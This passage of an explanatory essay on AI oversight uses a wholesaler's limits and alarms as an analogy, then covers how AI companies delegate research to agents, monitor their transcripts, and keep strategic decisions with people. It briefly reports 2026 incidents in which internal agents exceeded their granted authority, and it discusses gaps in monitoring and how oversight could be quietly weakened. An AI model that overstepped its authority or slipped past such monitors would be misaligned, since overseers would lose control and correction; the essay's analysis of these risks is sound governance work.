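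Sharing a limit creates new problems. A copy that buys glasses could use up the whole amount by noon and leave nothing for napkins, so the firm may need to reserve part of it for essential goods. If the program doesn't promptly release the money set aside for a cancelled order, that money stays tied up and could set off a false alarm. If the program fails, every copy has to stop unless the firm lets each one spend up to a fixed amount during the failure. Allowing $500 each would limit ten copies to $5,000 in total.

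### Alarms on the mix of decisions

A total can stay normal while its composition changes. The wholesaler might spend the same amount each month but twice as much with one supplier, or sell the same amount to fewer, larger customers. The firm can track each supplier's share of spending, each type of customer's share of sales, and average prices. It could also look for an unusual number of orders just below the agent's limit, which may mean the agent is splitting larger orders.

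Zillow had at least one such signal. According to Inman, an employee in southern California told Business Insider that 74% of owners who asked for an offer were accepting it, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. Barton gave a figure of about 10% for serious sellers across the whole business, so the two figures may cover different groups. A sudden rise in acceptances should still worry any buyer, because it may mean the buyer is offering too much.

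The table of napkin prices shows why the comparison needs a fixed starting point. An alarm that compares each price with last week's would only find a 1% rise each time. An alarm that goes off when the price is 5% above the one people last approved would stop the drift in week 5.

For figures that fluctuate, statisticians often use a *cumulative sum chart*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. If $x_t$ is this week's price change in per cent and $k$ is an allowance for normal movement, a program calculates

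$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose $k$ is 0.25 and $h$ is 3. A rise of 1% a week adds 0.75 each time, so the alarm goes off after four weeks. A single rise of 2% adds 1.75, which shrinks back to zero over the next seven weeks if the price stays still. But rises of 0.2% a week never register, even though they add up to 11% over a year. The firm should therefore use the fixed comparison as well.

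Many of these alarms will be false. If suppliers raise their prices by 6%, the agent may be right to pass the increase on, so tracking the gap between price and cost also helps. Chance causes false alarms too. If the firm checks 20 measures every week and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about ten a year. At two hours each, they would take about 20 hours a year to check, which is reasonable. If the chance is 5%, the firm will get about one a week, and staff may start to ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff did with its warning emails.

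### Reviewing the pattern as if it were a proposal

Limits and alarms only cover patterns that someone thought to measure. For the rest, the wholesaler's board can review what the agent has done every three months, as if someone had proposed all of it at the start. This gives the directors the kind of question that Kahn's travellers never got. The finance director, not the agent, should write the proposal from payment and sales records. It might read:

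> Move 70% of our glassware purchases to one supplier, raise prices by 14%, and accept the loss of a fifth of our small cafés.

The directors should answer separately whether they would have approved the pattern three months ago and whether the firm should continue it now. If they are asked only the second question, they may accept a pattern they would never have chosen, because it has become hard to undo. For example, if finding another glass supplier would take a year, the firm may have to keep the current one for now.

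Zillow's board could have asked the same questions in September 2021. The proposal would have been to borrow another $2 billion and hold more than seven times as much inventory as it had in December, with many of the houses likely to sell in the slower winter market. The directors might still have agreed, since prices had been rising and Opendoor was ahead. But they would have been deciding whether to bet on house prices rather than how quickly to catch up with a competitor.

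If five directors spend two hours on each quarterly review and the finance director spends a day preparing it, the reviews take about 72 hours a year. They can also raise false alarms. Sales to hotels may jump because one hotel replaced all its glasses, and directors may mistake the one-off order for a change of direction. The directors can wait another quarter before acting, unless the pattern is becoming hard to reverse.

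A board that dislikes surprises might also reverse a change that was working, as Intel's managers could have done with microprocessors. The directors should therefore look at the results before asking whether anyone planned the change. If the agent has moved towards hotels and profits have risen, they may make hotels the firm's strategy and give the agent new limits to match. If they decide against the change but can't undo it yet, they should at least tighten the limit that allowed it, so the firm doesn't become more dependent on hotels while they look for a way out.

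## Applying the method inside AI companies

Companies that build AI agents also use them to develop new models, so they face the wholesaler's question of how much to hand over, but on a much larger scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures quoted in Pistillo and colleagues' report on handoff. Mistakes may also last longer, because if an agent introduces a fault while helping to train a model, that model could pass it on to the models it later helps build.

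### From a broken button to a training run

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees get more open-ended work as they gain experience. A new engineer might fix an export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. The table sorts the work by how much depends on each decision.

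| Level | Decisions in AI development | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Writing code; running an agreed experiment | Usually little beyond that piece of work |
| Tactical | Choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them | How people, agents and computers spend the next weeks or months |
| Strategic | Approving a large training run, deploying a model, or weakening the oversight of agents | Which models exist, who can use them, and what anyone checks |

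The boundaries aren't exact. Picking the next experiment in a project is close to operational, while abandoning a whole field of research could be strategic.

Weakening oversight is the easiest of these decisions to put at the wrong level. Exempting one type of action from monitoring might take a single line in a settings file, just as the wholesaler's agent could change its minimum stock by editing one number. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the research group Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks includes committing large amounts of computing power to a project, but not relaxing the monitoring of agents. A company that used that list to sort its decisions would miss one that affects its control over all the others.

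### Who writes the code and who chooses the research

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and more than 90% by November. In September, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that agents at OpenAI did three days' work for every day a researcher worked. By November, they did 5.7 days' work.

Someone who tells an agent what to change and corrects its first attempt has steered the change, even if the agent wrote every line. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of who makes the decisions.

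Success rates are a little more informative. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Kahn reports that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed a person to intervene.

Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic measures the first on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and combine the parts. At the next level, "AI leads", an agent completes most of a task from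 a broad request, and people supervise it, correct it and approve the result.

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of its AI research and development was at the "collaborates" level or above. The share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic found no part of the work it measured in which Claude was fully autonomous.

"Leads" sounds more strategic than it is, because an agent can lead a task that somebody else chose. The 26% figure is also an average, which can hide important differences between lines of research. In a company with 100 equal lines, agents could lead about a quarter of the tasks in each line, or every task in 26 lines and none in the others. In the second case, people might not be closely following any of the work in those 26 lines.

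Agents have made some tactical decisions too. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents investigated whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak model did by itself and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the high score was only a partial success.

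Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. This is weak evidence for letting agents choose a company's research, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. Newer models have also done no better than older ones at picking the stronger of two research proposals.

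People still make the strategic decisions. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) states that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Pistillo and colleagues find that at Anthropic and OpenAI, the final say on consequential decisions belongs to senior staff, such as the chief executive or chief scientist, or to a safety committee.

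OpenAI has used this power to slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved. This resembles the staged investment that the wholesaler's board could use.

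### Fifty transcripts a week

At Anthropic, AI monitors read the transcripts of agents' sessions and flag about 100,000 a week as possibly harmful. That is one or two in every thousand. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from these figures:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50 \text{ million}, \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100 \text{ million}.$$

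People review about 50 of them a week, which is between one in a million and one in two million. If the wholesaler's manager checked one reorder in a million, it would take about 96 years to reach the first. OpenAI's figures imply a higher rate. Its monitors escalate between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' sessions for review.

These rates cover only dedicated safety reviews. Engineers also read code in their normal work, so people see much more than one millionth of what agents do. It is less certain how carefully they read it, since Anthropic has acknowledged that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

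The 50 transcripts aren't a random sample either. Monitors flag transcripts, and other AI systems filter and summarize those before a person sees any. When this works well, people spend their time on the worst cases, but they will almost certainly miss anything the monitors miss. Suppose 1,000 of 50 million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour and the monitors flag 900 of them. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding any of the other 100.

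Hiring a few more reviewers would hardly change that. The companies would learn more from planting known faults in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

Review also has to be fast enough. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues also consider a sudden rush of 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to review at 50 a week. A company would probably assign more reviewers in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how many it could find.

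### The three kinds of handoff

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate their research to agents until no person is involved. The process covers doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. They estimate that companies have handed over most of the work and are quickly handing over the review. Companies have handed over decision-making the least, but Pistillo and colleagues consider that the most serious step.

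AI agents need more oversight for strategic decisions than for operational ones, partly because strategic decisions can do more damage. An agent that makes code run faster can affect only that code, at least in its official role. An agent that set research priorities could steer a company towards models that are harder to monitor, or waste safety researchers' time on useless experiments. If it could also authorize deployments, it could release other agents without adequate safeguards. Bad strategic decisions are also harder to detect, because a research agenda has no pass-or-fail tests like those used for code.

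This fits the organization theorists' view of higher-level decisions, but low-level work isn't necessarily safe. Agents already filter training data and help score models' answers during training, so a faulty or hostile agent could influence the next model without having authority to set priorities. In a series of incidents in 2026, agents that the leading AI companies were using internally exceeded the authority people had given them.

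The report is less convincing about how far companies have handed decisions to AI. Its summary treats the rise in AI-led work to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. But an AI can lead a task without making those decisions, and a later passage confirms that people still control them.

The summary also claims that companies expect to take people out of the process completely in 2027 or 2028, and cites OpenAI as one source. But OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". Its chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have written that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. A company may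 have agents able to run its research in 2028 and still not give them the authority to do so, though competitors could pressure it to.

### Seven things to measure

Outsiders can't check any of this reliably, because each company chooses what to publish and how to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards, CAISSI, to draw up a common set of measures.

| Proposed measure | How to measure it | What companies have published |
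|---|---|---|
| Detection of faults | Share of planted faults that get past both monitors and people | Tests of monitors, but not of the people behind them |
| Time to repair | Time from an agent's action to a flag, a review and a fix | Typical review times and some individual cases |
| Autonomy | Level for each type of task, marking lines of research that agents lead throughout | Overall shares at Anthropic; success rates by type of task at OpenAI |
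| Resources | Computing power that agents can use for experiments at their own discretion | No comparable figure |
| Non-delegable decisions | A list of decisions that only people may authorize | No full list |
| Human judgement | Share of agents' flawed proposals that people override | No test results |
| Broken limits | A description of each case where an agent made a reserved decision | Reports on some incidents |

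Publishing a list of non-delegable decisions would take a company little effort. The last measure in the table depends on such a list, because without one nobody can tell whether an agent has made a decision that the company had reserved for people. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the list could include expensive training runs, scaling up experiments, deployments inside or outside the company, reductions in oversight of agents, and the retirement of models.

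The list would need limits on totals as well as on single runs, like the limits on the wholesaler's orders. If each of 30,000 agents could use $100 of computing power a day without asking, together they could spend $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, on research that nobody had approved as a whole.

### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic has told investors that it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it hasn't said which ones. It has made a firmer promise about outside scrutiny. It plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would report on incidents and on measures such as the share of work that AI leads.

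OpenAI's statement that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy describes its current practice, but doesn't commit it to keeping those decisions with people however capable its agents become. OpenAI wants regulators to make AI companies, including itself, publish their progress towards self-improving AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It has also listed reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which consequential decisions the leading AI companies have committed to keeping with people.

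In 2024, before most of this delegation happened, an international group of outside scientists called for a stricter rule, a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, noted that nobody had settled what counts as meaningful approval. After a workshop with 20 experts, they recommended that developers thoroughly understand how their models are trained and tested, and detect any agent that seriously misuses computing power. They also advised developers not to let AI assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

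Clymer and colleagues wanted these measures in place by the time agents automated most of a company's research. They defined this threshold as the point where giving up agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the typical respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. If so, they would lose three quarters of their output without AI, and Anthropic had probably passed the threshold already. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller, but even a doubling would put the company close to the threshold.

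### The case for delegating more

People slow AI research down. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The agent may have had no more work to do for some of that time, but the figure still suggests that companies could gain a lot by removing routine approvals.

They would gain much less by removing strategic ones. By a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967, if people's steps take a share $h$ of the original time, and agents do everything else $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

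$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

Suppose it takes 100 days to develop a model, including two days for executives to approve the training run and the release. The table shows how the value of skipping those two days changes as agents get faster.

| Speed of the other work | Total time | Share spent on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 100 days | 2% |
| Twice as fast | 51 days | 4% |
| Ten times as fast | 11.8 days | 17% |
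| A hundred times as fast | 3 days | 67% |

The current speed-up is probably closer to twofold than tenfold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Globaia, summarizing the same assessment, adds that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. At this pace, having people approve strategic decisions delays a company very little. If agents became a hundred times faster, a two-day wait for approval would seem enormous, so a company that intends to keep people in charge of these decisions should commit to it before then.

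Competition makes waiting riskier. Anthropic expects that an early lead in AI that helps build its successors could become permanent, so a company that kept people in charge might fear losing to one that didn't. The usual reply is to bind all companies to the same rules. Pachocki has proposed common requirements for when companies may continue scaling, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, but governments and rival companies would have to agree on them.

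Another reason not to leave the amount of review to each company is that the company doesn't bear all of the loss from a mistake. Suppose a week's delay to review a release costs $20 million, and reviewers catch half of unsafe releases. If an unsafe release would cost the company $1 billion, the review is worthwhile for the company when the chance that the release is unsafe exceeds 4%. If it would also cost other people $9 billion, the review is worthwhile for society when the chance exceeds 0.4%. A company that counted only its own losses would skip the review when the chance was between 0.4% and 4%, even though society would benefit from it.

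The best argument for delegating review to AI is that it can cover far more work than people can. No staff could read 50 million transcripts a week. Anthropic's automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase, and the company calculated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had missed. OpenAI uses an extra 20% of computing power for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web.

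But the automated reviewer would also have missed about two thirds of the bugs. Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Anthropic claims to cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI claims to cover only most settings. People can't go back to reviewing every session, but these weaknesses justify keeping them in charge of decisions about the monitors, including what to monitor, which exceptions to allow, and whether tests show that the monitors work.

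### Where oversight rises with level and where it doesn't

Nominally, the companies oversee higher-level decisions more closely. Agents write most of the code with little dedicated human review, people choose most of the research goals, and senior staff approve large training runs and deployments.

The weakest point is the evidence that those senior staff receive. Agents help create the tests for new models, then filter, analyse and summarize the results. An executive who decides whether to deploy a model may therefore rely on a series of choices that agents made, much as specialists in the farming trial mostly adopted the methods their agent favoured. Executives could ask people to rerun a few important tests from the original data, which would be practical because companies make far fewer deployment decisions than code changes.

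Companies also judge for themselves when they need stricter rules. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and the company announced in November that it might soon reach that threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic already has. Someone outside the company could make that judgement, just as the wholesaler has someone other than its agent classify the agent's proposals.

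Outsiders don't yet have enough information to apply the method inside AI companies publicly. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its data and staff, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the assessment.

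Anthropic redacted details that it thought could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger if speed is part of the problem. But that danger is much smaller for a list of the decisions that people must make, or for the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. Companies could confidentially give a government body the details that would help competitors, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest.
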